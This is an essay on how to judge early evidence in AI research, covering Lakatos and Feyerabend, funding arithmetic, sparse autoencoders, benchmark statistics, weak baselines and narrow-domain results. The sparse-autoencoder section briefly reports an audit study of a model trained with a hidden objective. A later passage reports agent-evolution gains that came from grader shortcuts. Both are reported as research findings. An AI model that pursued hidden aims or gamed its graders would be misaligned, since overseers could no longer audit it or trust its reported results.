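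Zahar's amendment suggests a way to apply the standard to AI, where researchers mostly build systems and seldom predict facts about nature. Raising the score on a benchmark that a team tuned its method for is like explaining a fact that a theory was built to explain. Success at something the team did not design for should count for more. By this standard, AlexNet's later use in describing videos was better evidence for neural networks than another point or two on image classification would have been.

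Lakatos's standard also allows for crude first attempts. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun, which contradicts his third law of motion. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size, and let them pull on one another. He knew the early versions were false and roughly how he would replace them. So a first system that works only in a toy setting is little evidence against its programme if the researchers have a plan for moving beyond that setting. Lakatos thought much less of work that moved from one patch to the next without such a plan, even when some of the patches led to successful predictions.

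### How long the evidence takes

Evidence that a programme is progressive sometimes comes quickly. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, tells how the physicist Niels Bohr published a model of the hydrogen atom in 1913 which predicted the wavelengths of the light that hydrogen gives off. One known series of spectral lines did not fit. Bohr replied that these lines came from helium that had lost an electron, and predicted that they would appear in a tube filled with helium and chlorine. They did. The experimenter Alfred Fowler then pointed out that the wavelengths were still slightly wrong. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, whereas the nucleus and the electron both move around their common centre of gravity. To allow for this, one replaces the electron's mass mₑ with

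mₑ / (1 + mₑ/mₙ)

where mₙ is the mass of the nucleus. Fowler conceded the point. The whole exchange took place within the year, and when Einstein heard about the helium lines he called Bohr's theory one of the greatest discoveries. Later experiments found further series of hydrogen lines, in 1914, 1922 and 1924, but physicists already had good reason in 1913 to take the programme seriously.

Bohr was lucky that others could test his predictions with a gas tube. William Prout had to rely on much poorer experimental techniques. In 1815 he proposed that the atomic weights of all pure chemical elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, and Prout blamed impurities. His followers spent decades purifying their samples and overturned one theory of purification after another, but the fractions remained. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas concluded that the idea had no foundation. About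 fifty years later, Ernest Rutherford's school, which was working on something else, found that two forms of an element can behave identically in every chemical reaction and still differ in weight. Prout's followers and their critics had both wrongly assumed that chemical purification could separate such forms.

Sometimes the only available test is unrepresentative. Enrico Fermi published a theory of beta decay, a form of radioactivity, in the early 1930s, and it disagreed sharply with data on the substance that physicists mostly used to study the process. According to Lakatos, nobody could have detected any serious sign by 1936 that the programme was progressive. Two physicists whom Lakatos quotes wrote thirty years later that the substance had been an unfair test, since its behaviour was a very special case. Physicists had relied on it because it was the only suitable source until they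 could make artificial radioactive nuclei in quantity. Bohr publicly supported Fermi's theory in 1936 and turned out to be right, but Lakatos thought he had lent it more authority than the evidence then justified.

Lakatos concluded that there is no "instant rationality", meaning no method for judging a theory conclusively as soon as the evidence is in. He said that programmes may take decades to succeed empirically, and that critics should treat new ones leniently. He also denied that any experiment is crucial when it happens. Thomas Young claimed in 1802 that his double-slit experiment decided between the wave and particle theories of light, but physicists accepted this only after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory much further and supporters of the particle theory had failed to keep up.

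In 1974 Peter Urbach, working with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the environmental programme, which tried to explain differences in IQ scores between groups by their environments, was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large gains in scores from one generation to the next. Heredity could not explain these gains, because the higher-scoring groups were the children or grandchildren of the lower-scoring ones, and the environmental programme overtook its rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lakatos's methodology allows for such reversals, but describes this one as at least a little embarrassing.

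These cases are a biased sample, so they do not establish that early judgement is worthless. Lakatos chose programmes that people still remember, and he had no reason to list the hundreds that degenerated and never recovered. His cases show that recovery is possible but not how often it happens, which a funder would want to know.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that Lakatos's standard for judging research programmes has practical force only with a time limit. Otherwise nobody can tell when to apply it, and supporters of a degenerating programme can always say that its best years are still to come. But he also asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?", since a time limit may force a programme to close just before it recovers.

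Prout's programme shows why any particular time limit would be hard to justify. With a limit of thirty years after Stas's verdict, chemists would have given up about twenty years too soon. A limit long enough to avoid that mistake would have to allow half a century of disappointing results, which wouldn't help a funder who has to decide this spring.

Lakatos replied in print that Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused appraising a programme with advising people what to do. His standard is for judging how a programme is doing. He held that someone may rationally stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, as long as they do not deny its poor record. He accepted that people may play a risky game, but wrote that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk".

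The reply concedes a great deal, because a standard that only appraises gives no grounds for telling a researcher to stop and no estimate of the chance that things will improve. Feyerabend compared this to a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone. The standard still requires researchers to keep an honest record of their results, which has some value in a field where authors can choose which results to publicise. But that is much less than the rule for separating good science from bad that Lakatos had set out to find.

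Lakatos also did not keep to the distinction. In the same note, he wrote that people who stick to a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private, because journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money. This is advice, and it is fairly severe. A chemist in 1860 could perhaps have carried on privately with some glassware, but a modern AI researcher without money has no compute, so withdrawing funding ends the work. Lakatos allowed that such decisions need common sense and that there must be a possibility of appeal, but he did not say how an editor should recognise a programme that deserves to win an appeal.

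Lakatos would have had a full answer to Feyerabend's scepticism if he had lived to write it, Feyerabend sometimes suggested. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the surviving letters contain jokes and threats but no trace of such an answer, and the problem is still open. Forrai, in *Lakatos, Reason and History*, suspects that Lakatos said so little against this scepticism because he had no means of answering it.

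The dilemma is hard to escape for anyone who wants a rule that sorts programmes into those to continue and those to abandon. It matters less if a programme's record is treated only as evidence about its prospects. A funder can then halve a budget, pay for one decisive experiment, or keep two people on a problem that used to have twenty, without setting a date after which it is irrational to hope for success. But the funder still needs some way of judging whether work is worth doing when it is unlikely to succeed.

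### Promise and pursuit

Larry Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance, in which scientists decide whether to believe a theory or treat it as established, from the context of pursuit, in which they decide whether to work on it. A theory may be well worth working on even when the evidence is too weak for anyone to accept it. Laudan proposed the rate at which a theory has been solving problems as a sign that it deserves pursuit. A young theory with few successes can do well on this measure if they are coming quickly.

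In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) holds that Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were rational to pursue the theory that bacteria caused many stomach ulcers at a time when the evidence as a whole was against it. When they began work around 1980, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers. Extensive research supported the acid theory, which had led to reasonably successful treatments, and a well-known 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Marshall and Warren eventually won a Nobel prize for their work.

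If so, something other than evidence must have supported their choice. Fleisher calls the relevant features of a theory promise reasons. Evidence for a theory T raises the probability that T is true:

P(T | E) > P(T)

A promise reason makes it more likely that working on a theory will lead to successful inquiry, which can happen even if the theory is false. Testability is the clearest example. Most testable theories are false, so being testable is hardly evidence for a theory, but people learn something from a good test whatever the result. A useful analogy is also a promise reason. Thinking of gas atoms as billiard balls suggested new predictions, and people could learn from those that failed. Even an anomaly, which counts against a theory's truth, may be a reason to work on that theory.

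Fleisher puts promise reasons in a wider class of inquisitive reasons, which also includes facts about the social circumstances of research. He argues that all of them are epistemic reasons, like evidence, and not merely practical ones like the wish for a prize. More importantly here, people can assess such reasons immediately, for example by checking whether an idea is testable or how many others are working on it.

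The ulcer case makes signs of promise look like a better guide to success than they are. Marshall and Warren are famous because they were right, but many testable ideas with a stubborn champion went nowhere. A list of promising features also omits the costs of pursuing an idea. Duerr and Fischer argue in *Rationally Warranted Promise* (2025) that an idea is worth pursuing if the intellectual gains one can reasonably expect from it, such as better explanations or greater unity, compare favourably with the costs of the work. The judgement is comparative, so an idea can stop being worth pursuing because a better one has turned up, even though the idea itself has not changed.

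A simple calculation shows how far this departs from picking winners. Suppose that a project costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of producing a method worth $4 million. Otherwise it produces nothing. Its expected value is

0.05 × $4,000,000 − $100,000 = $100,000

so it is worth funding, although it will probably fail. A forecaster who says "this will fail" about every such project will be right 95% of the time, and a funder who acts on those forecasts will never get a useful method. A funder who backs twenty independent projects of this kind spends $2 million and can expect one success worth $4 million. There is still a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all twenty fail, in which case the policy will look foolish afterwards even though it was sound.

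Early evidence improves the bargain without identifying the winner. Let the first $20,000 of the budget pay for a pilot, which gives a good result for 80% of the ideas that would eventually succeed and for 20% of the others. Then

P(success | good pilot) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

After a bad pilot, the chance of success is about 1.3%. Finishing the project costs another $80,000, which is worth paying if that chance is above 2%, so the funder should continue after a good pilot and stop after a bad one. This raises the expected value from $100,000 to about $122,000, though five out of six continued projects will still fail.

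The pilot also gives some support to Fleisher's view of testability. If the funder had to pay for the whole project at once, they would lose $20,000 on average on an idea with only a 2% chance of success. With the pilot, they gain about $27,000 on average, because most of the failures are cheap.

This partly answers Feyerabend. The stopping point depends on the remaining cost, the possible payoff and the current odds, so no fixed number of years is needed. Like any time limit, the rule will end some programmes that would have recovered. Here it ends work on one in five of the ideas that would have succeeded, but continuing with everything would cost more than losing them.

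The weak point is that the numbers, including the pilot's reliability, are guesses. Nobody can observe that an idea has a 5% chance of success, yet without a pilot, the investment is worth making at 5% but not at 2%. If the pilot's test material is as unrepresentative as the substance in Fermi's case, a bad result means very little. A good decision doesn't require knowing which idea will succeed, but it does require roughly correct odds. Optimists can also justify almost anything by imagining a large enough payoff.

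### A programme still in progress: sparse autoencoders

Both standards are easier to apply to programmes whose outcomes are already known. Sparse autoencoders are a fairer test because specialists still disagree about their value. They are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs.

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single position in the list, called a neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. The programme's core idea is that the activations are nevertheless sums of many separate features, each with a meaning, and that only a few are active at any moment. There may be far more features than neurons.

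A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these features. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of which should be zero, and then rebuilds x from f. If x̂ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term rewards features for making sense to people, so if the resulting features do make sense, that is mild evidence in the programme's favour.

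The first well-known results came from very small models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Some responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew script. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues independently obtained similar results with small models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

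In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model of the time. Before that, a sceptic could reasonably have said that the method might work only on toy models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at a high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This was a good result by Lakatos's standard, because the core implies that changing a feature should change the model's behaviour in a way that fits the feature's meaning, and the training formula did not guarantee that.

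Another problem was that the SAEs rebuilt activations imperfectly, and what they left out evidently mattered to the model's performance. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute.

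In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more serious setback in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Its baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the raw activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on types of request absent from its training data. Classifiers built from a modest number of SAE features did well on familiar types of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, which matter most for safety. Training the SAEs on conversations closed about half of the gap. The team decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it still expected them to be useful for some purposes.

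Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had already reported a similar failure in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which compared SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones on 113 datasets. Many people had expected SAEs to bring a real gain on this kind of task. The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which SAEs ought to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels, but found no consistent advantage over well-chosen baselines.

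Defenders replied that this was the wrong kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues titled a 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone who knows what to look for and has labelled examples can train a probe, but an SAE may help someone who does not know what is in the model. This defence narrows the programme's claims after a failure, which would have made Lakatos suspicious, but it can be tested, since it implies that SAEs should do better than simpler methods at open-ended discovery.

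The evidence for that claim is encouraging but mixed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and SAEs were among their tools. But these teams could also search the training data and question the model, so it isn't clear how much the SAEs added. The team that failed had no access to the model's internals or its training data.

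The best case for the programme is probably a finding about poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what part of a network computes instead of copying its activations. They found that when a model wrote rhymed couplets, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were active before the second line began. They had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Nobody had built the method to find this early choice of rhyme, and the intervention confirmed it. The researchers also wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

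The disagreement continued into 2026. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs and transcoders for its open models, although its interpretability team had by then turned towards problems with measurable outcomes and trying the simplest method first. Two months later Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues challenged the core more directly in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). On artificial data with known features, they found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. On real activations, SAEs with important parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for trained SAEs. If that holds generally, the readable features that started the programme were much weaker evidence for its core than they appeared in 2023. It would not explain away the rhyming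 result, which rests on interventions and on a different kind of network.

Lakatos's standard does not clearly settle whether this programme is progressive or degenerating. Its researchers have predicted and found some new things, such as the rhymes, so it could be called progressive. It could also be called degenerating, because simpler probes did better on tasks where many of its supporters expected it to win. The answer depends largely on whether transcoders belong to the same programme. If its core claim is that networks are made of sparse, meaningful features, transcoders are a change in the protective belt and their successes count. Those successes belong to a successor programme if the core claim is that SAEs in particular recover those features.

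It is easier to judge whether SAEs are worth pursuing. They can be tested for much less than it costs to train a large model, and the negative results were informative enough to change what researchers did next. A method that reliably revealed unexpected aims in a powerful AI system would be very valuable, so even modest odds of success justify some further work. They do not justify having most of a subfield work on SAEs, particularly when linear probes are available and other groups are already training SAEs. Google DeepMind could therefore have been right to move its researchers to other work, and Anthropic right to continue, because the value of adding a researcher depends on what that person would otherwise do and how many others are working on the same idea.

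## Small datasets: whether the gain is real

A sceptic's first objection to a new result is often that it was tested on very little data. Researchers can investigate this immediately, partly through simple arithmetic on the number of test items. The answer also depends on how the original comparison was made, and recent audits suggest that this causes more trouble than the number of items.

### Sampling error

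The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the similar questions that its makers could have asked. Sampling error is the difference between a system's score on the sample and the score it would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. Nobody can observe this error directly, but one can estimate its typical size, called the standard error. For a system that answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

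SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

On a 30-question test, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, so the system's true level could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. If a second system takes a separate test of the same length, the errors of both scores affect the difference:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 13 points

On a 30-question test, a lead of 10 percentage points is only three questions. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the lead is very weak evidence that one system is better.

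The same reasoning gives the number of questions that researchers need in order to detect a true difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)) / δ²

The 1.96 gives the test a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With both scores near 50% and a true difference of 5 points, n is about 1,570 questions for each system.

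Researchers usually give both systems the same questions, which reduces the number of questions they need. If a test happens to contain too many questions that are hard for every system, or too many that are easy, both scores shift together and the difference between them hardly changes. Only the questions that exactly one system gets right help to tell the two apart. If these make up a share d of the test, d − δ² replaces the sum in the formula's second bracket. The table assumes scores near 50%, 80% power and, in the last column, d = 30%.

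| True gain | Questions per system, separate tests | Questions in total, same test for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,570 | 930 |
| 10 points | 390 | 230 |
| 20 points | 100 | 50 |

Language models add another source of chance because they generate text partly at random and may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Researchers can reduce this variation by asking each question several times. In one of Miller's examples, taking ten answers instead of one to each of a test's 198 questions lowers the smallest gain the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More repeats would help less and less, since they cannot remove the effect of chance on which questions were chosen for the test.

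The 2012 video system does well by this standard. It produced at least one true sentence for 49.4% of 749 clips, with a standard error of only 1.8 percentage points. The lack of a baseline was a far more serious weakness than the size of the test set.

### A retest of reasoning models

Researchers who work on mathematical reasoning often test their models on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose 2024 set has 30 problems. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, several groups took a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 and tried to improve it by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts many problems, and training makes the kinds of answers that earn a reward more likely. The groups reported results obtained with different software, settings and numbers of runs.

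Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested these models under uniform conditions, with the best settings for each and ten runs on each AIME set. DeepSeek's unimproved model averaged 28.7% on the 2024 problems, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The three Open-RS models, whose makers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other benchmarks, averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that moving a model to a different computer cluster could change its score by up to 8 points.

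Some gains remained. A model called DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% on the 2024 problems, a lead of 8.3 points, and was 8 points ahead on the 2025 problems. With ten runs each, its 2024 lead is about three standard errors, counting only the variation between runs, while the largest Open-RS lead is less than one. Models trained to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) also kept most of their gains. One of them, OpenThinker, scored 30.5%, compared with 12.3% for its starting point. The noise was large, but ten runs were enough to separate some real gains from the rest.

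### Weak baselines

A fair comparison also needs a properly tuned baseline. Nearly every method has settings that affect its performance, and researchers have an obvious reason to spend more time tuning their own method than a rival's. The new method then wins partly because of the extra tuning. A larger test set doesn't correct this and only gives a more precise measurement of the unfair difference.

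*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences held between 2015 and 2018. The researchers could reproduce the published results of seven, using the original code and data. Carefully tuned simple methods, such as recommending whatever similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everybody put the right item among the first five suggestions 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural method. A larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) reached a similar conclusion about metric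 learning, which trains networks to place similar items close together.

Sometimes researchers leave out the relevant baseline. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which is the removal of parts of a trained network to make it smaller. More than a quarter of the papers contained no comparison with an earlier pruning method, and another quarter contained a comparison with only one. The papers covered 195 combinations of dataset and network, and even the most common combination appeared in just 22 papers. Blalock and colleagues therefore could not say which methods were best, but they could say with some confidence that pruning works, because many groups had shrunk networks substantially with little loss of accuracy. A subfield can thus make real progress even when nobody knows which of its papers contributed.

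These habits have persisted. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract results from 885 papers on learning from networks of linked items, such as molecules or citations. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% gave at least one method a significantly lower score than another paper had already reported for it. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, since a paper with many baselines is more likely to include at least one low score, and some of the scores may come from slightly different tests. The rate was lower on a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public list of the best results, probably because authors can look up what a baseline should score.

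A baseline can also be weak without anyone having neglected it. The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, and several groups had reported that mixing the two stages worked better. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two software bugs. The more serious one was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training package. Under a memory-saving option, it split each batch of examples into portions but trained the model only on the first. The bug affected the fine-tuned baselines but not the mixed methods, which ran on other software. Fixing both bugs raised a fine-tuned model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. The full standard recipe then averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with a published average of 53.2% for the best of five mixed methods.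 That mixed method still scored higher on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%.

Checking for a weak baseline is becoming easier. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had each introduced a deep-learning method. They had a language model write a single-script baseline for each task, with at most 30 minutes of computing and no graphics processors. On 12 of the 36 tasks, the typical script did at least as well as the published method. Nearly a third of the scripts used a neural-network library, so not all were simple, and the model usually had access to the score it had to match. Even so, a reviewer could have had such a comparison within an hour.

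### The best of many runs

Researchers can also produce a gain out of nothing by running a system several times and reporting the best score. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. DeepSeek's unimproved model averaged 28.7% on AIME with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so its best run in ten would be expected to score

28.7 + 1.54 × 4.8 ≈ 36%

That is close to DeepScaleR's 37.0%, which was an average. The same thing happens less visibly when a team tries ten versions of a method and keeps the one that did best on the test. The usual remedy is to choose the version on one set of questions and report its score on another.

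The problem is acute for systems that improve themselves, because they repeatedly select among versions by score. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies of such systems. Of these, 60% tested the final system on tasks that played no part in selection, and only 22% checked at least two complete reruns of the process.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured how much this matters for "agent evolution", in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions or notes that guide an AI agent and the highest-scoring version is kept. In the 171 results they collected from nine papers, the new method's median lead over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averages over more than one run of the method. The team then did 1,030 runs of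 its own and found that confirming a 3.4-point lead would take between 5 and 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. On the noisiest benchmark, comparing four methods with one run each would identify the best one 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

### Random rewards and leaked questions

A gain can be much too large to be due to chance and still be misleading. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that many RL researchers used, and tested it on 500 mathematics problems. Its score rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random. The standard error of a difference on 500 questions is about 3 points, so sampling error cannot explain either gain. But random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any from them.

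The random reward works like a placebo. If it produces most of the improvement, a new reward that produces slightly more deserves little of the credit. Shao and colleagues also found that random and incorrect rewards mostly failed to help models from other families. In a revised version of the paper, they explain that a rule in the training algorithm can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. This model often reasoned by writing computer code, without running it, and its answers were right more often when it did. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

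Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suspected a simpler cause. They examined seven popular RL papers, including this one, and concluded that most had understated how well the models performed before training. Shao and colleagues had started from a score of about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model on the same benchmark. With that higher starting score, the gain from random rewards would shrink to about 6 points. But this compares scores from two test procedures, and the better procedure might also have raised the trained model's score. Both models would have to be tested the same way to find out.

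Leaked test questions are another possible cause. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model can recall an answer without working it out. Researchers can check for this by using questions written after the model's training data ended. On AIME problems from 2024, random rewards raised scores by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which were new to all the models, every reward other than the true one changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. If leakage caused the gain, one would expect it to shrink like this on new questions, although 4.5 points on a 30-question test is little more than one question.

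*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also reports tests of random and even inverted rewards, and attributes unreliable RL results to contaminated data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how the training might activate memorised answers inside the network. Its experiments count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what a sceptic would want demonstrated. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments with training data that Qwen's makers had not used, as far as the researchers could tell from published lists. The model is therefore less likely to have already seen the training problems, but test questions could still have leaked. The exact mixture of causes is still uncertain, but it is much clearer that a large gain on this one model was poor evidence that a new reward worked.

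### When a few items are enough

Small test sets do not hide large effects. On two separate 30-question tests, a true gain of about 36 points has an 80% chance of showing up as statistically significant. On a shared test, the requirement is lower. Suppose the new system solves six questions that the old one failed, and fails none that the old one solved. If the two were equally good, each of those six questions would be equally likely to favour either system, and the chance that all six would favour the same one is

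2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%

On a test of thirty questions, a gain of six, or 20 points, can be convincing if the new system also gets right everything the old one did. If it misses two questions that the old system got right, it has to get ten right that the old one missed. A few AI methods do produce gains this large, but a typical lead of 3 or 4 points is far too small to be convincing on such a test.

A single example can be enough when the claim is that something can be done at all. In October 2026 one correct refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis settled the matter, and nobody asked for a sample of thirty. The example has to be something that luck would hardly ever produce, even allowing for the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance q of succeeding by luck, then the chance of at least one lucky success in m attempts is

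1 − (1 − q)^m

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 0.3% after three attempts and 63% after a thousand. A striking example therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many attempts they made. Someone who saw only the 2012 system's sentence "The upright person hit the big ball" could not have guessed that judges rejected nearly three-quarters of its sentences. An example also fails as evidence if the system could have copied the answer from its training data.

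A large effect removes the worry about sampling error but not the other worries. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains from agent evolution and mostly found shortcuts, such as learning the only answer format that a grader would credit. Adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. After the team repaired the tests, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. An unusually large gain is therefore a reason to check how the test is scored.

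### How long it takes to find out

Researchers can often settle within months whether a gain is real. Hochlehnert and colleagues published their retest in April 2025, three months after the release of R1, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* followed *Spurious Rewards* by one month. Neither check required waiting to see whether anyone adopted the methods.

Other checks have taken much longer. The DeepSpeed bug dated from September 2024, and Limozin and colleagues reported its effect on these comparisons in April 2026. Some of the recommendation methods had been in print for up to four years before anyone published a comparison with well-tuned simple ones. Researchers could have found the first problem at any time by training the same baseline with two different software packages, and the second by spending an afternoon tuning a simple method.

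Replication can also be difficult or give mixed results. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues could not reproduce 11 of the 18 methods they examined, usually because code or data were missing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports new tests of five methods for making language models more truthful. None fully reproduced its published results, but three showed a similar trend. For one of these three, the tests confirmed the gain in accuracy but not the claim that it came without a loss of helpfulness. AI agents may eventually do such work routinely, but in *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether they can reproduce machine-learning papers, the best agent succeeded with only 15% of the papers that required reimplementing the method. When an agent fails to reproduce a result, the failure may easily be due to the agent rather than the paper.

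## Limited domains: whether the result carries over

A gain can pass all of these checks and still hold only for the kind of material researchers tested it on. Sceptics object that a result concerns toy blocks, a few video games or one branch of school mathematics, and that most problems people care about are not like that. This objection is usually harder to settle than the one about small datasets.

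To conclude that a method that works in a narrow domain will also work in a wide one, we must assume that the narrow domain contains the difficulty of the wide one. A learner driver can practise steering and braking in an empty car park, but not dealing with other drivers. The assumption also fails if a difficulty is present in the narrow domain but grows much faster than the domain does. Suppose a program has to consider every group of three facts in its memory. With 100 facts there are 161,700 groups, and with 10,000 facts there are about 167 billion, so the program has about a million times as much work to do with a hundred times as many facts.

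### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and early machine translation researcher, called forgetting this premise the fallacy of the first step. He thought that getting a computer from not doing something at all to doing it badly was usually much easier than getting it from there to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of early AI, took up the idea. Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), quotes his complaint about researchers who imagined a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to crediting the first monkey up a tree with progress towards a moon landing.

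The joke works because climbing a tree involves none of the difficulties of space flight, but it doesn't show which AI results are like the monkey's climb. Mitchell gives the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as examples of systems that people hailed as steps towards general AI. Deep Blue's methods led to little outside games, but later language models have solved open problems in mathematics.

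Nor is a narrow success worthless as evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a method will extend to the wide domain change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(narrow success | it extends) / P(narrow success | it does not)

Suppose one method in ten would extend beyond a narrow domain, and all of those succeed within it. If nine in ten of the other methods, the dead ends, also succeed there, a narrow success raises the chance that a method will extend only from 10% to 11%. If one in five of the dead ends succeed, the chance rises to 36%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how easily a dead-end method could have produced the same demonstration, and people can get some idea of that at the time from what earlier dead ends achieved.

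### SHRDLU and the table of blocks

Terry Winograd wrote the program SHRDLU at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1968 and 1970. Its user typed English sentences about a simulated table with blocks, pyramids and a box, and the program answered questions and moved the objects. When Winograd told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, the program worked out which block he meant, stated its interpretation and did as he asked. It could explain why it had made an earlier move. It could also build a "steeple" after the user defined the word.

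Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, explained why he had chosen such a small world. People use everything they know when they interpret a sentence, so a program that knew only grammar would understand little, but nobody could give a program all of a person's knowledge. In a tiny world, he could give it thorough knowledge of the few things there.

The program used this knowledge while it was still working out the grammar. Given the order "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", it first grouped "the blue pyramid on the block" as one phrase and immediately searched its database for a blue pyramid sitting on a block. There was none, so it dropped that reading and looked for a block in the box to put the pyramid on. This resolves ambiguity elegantly, but it relies on a complete list of the objects in the world and their positions. Nobody has such a list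 for an ordinary kitchen, let alone for everything a newspaper might mention.

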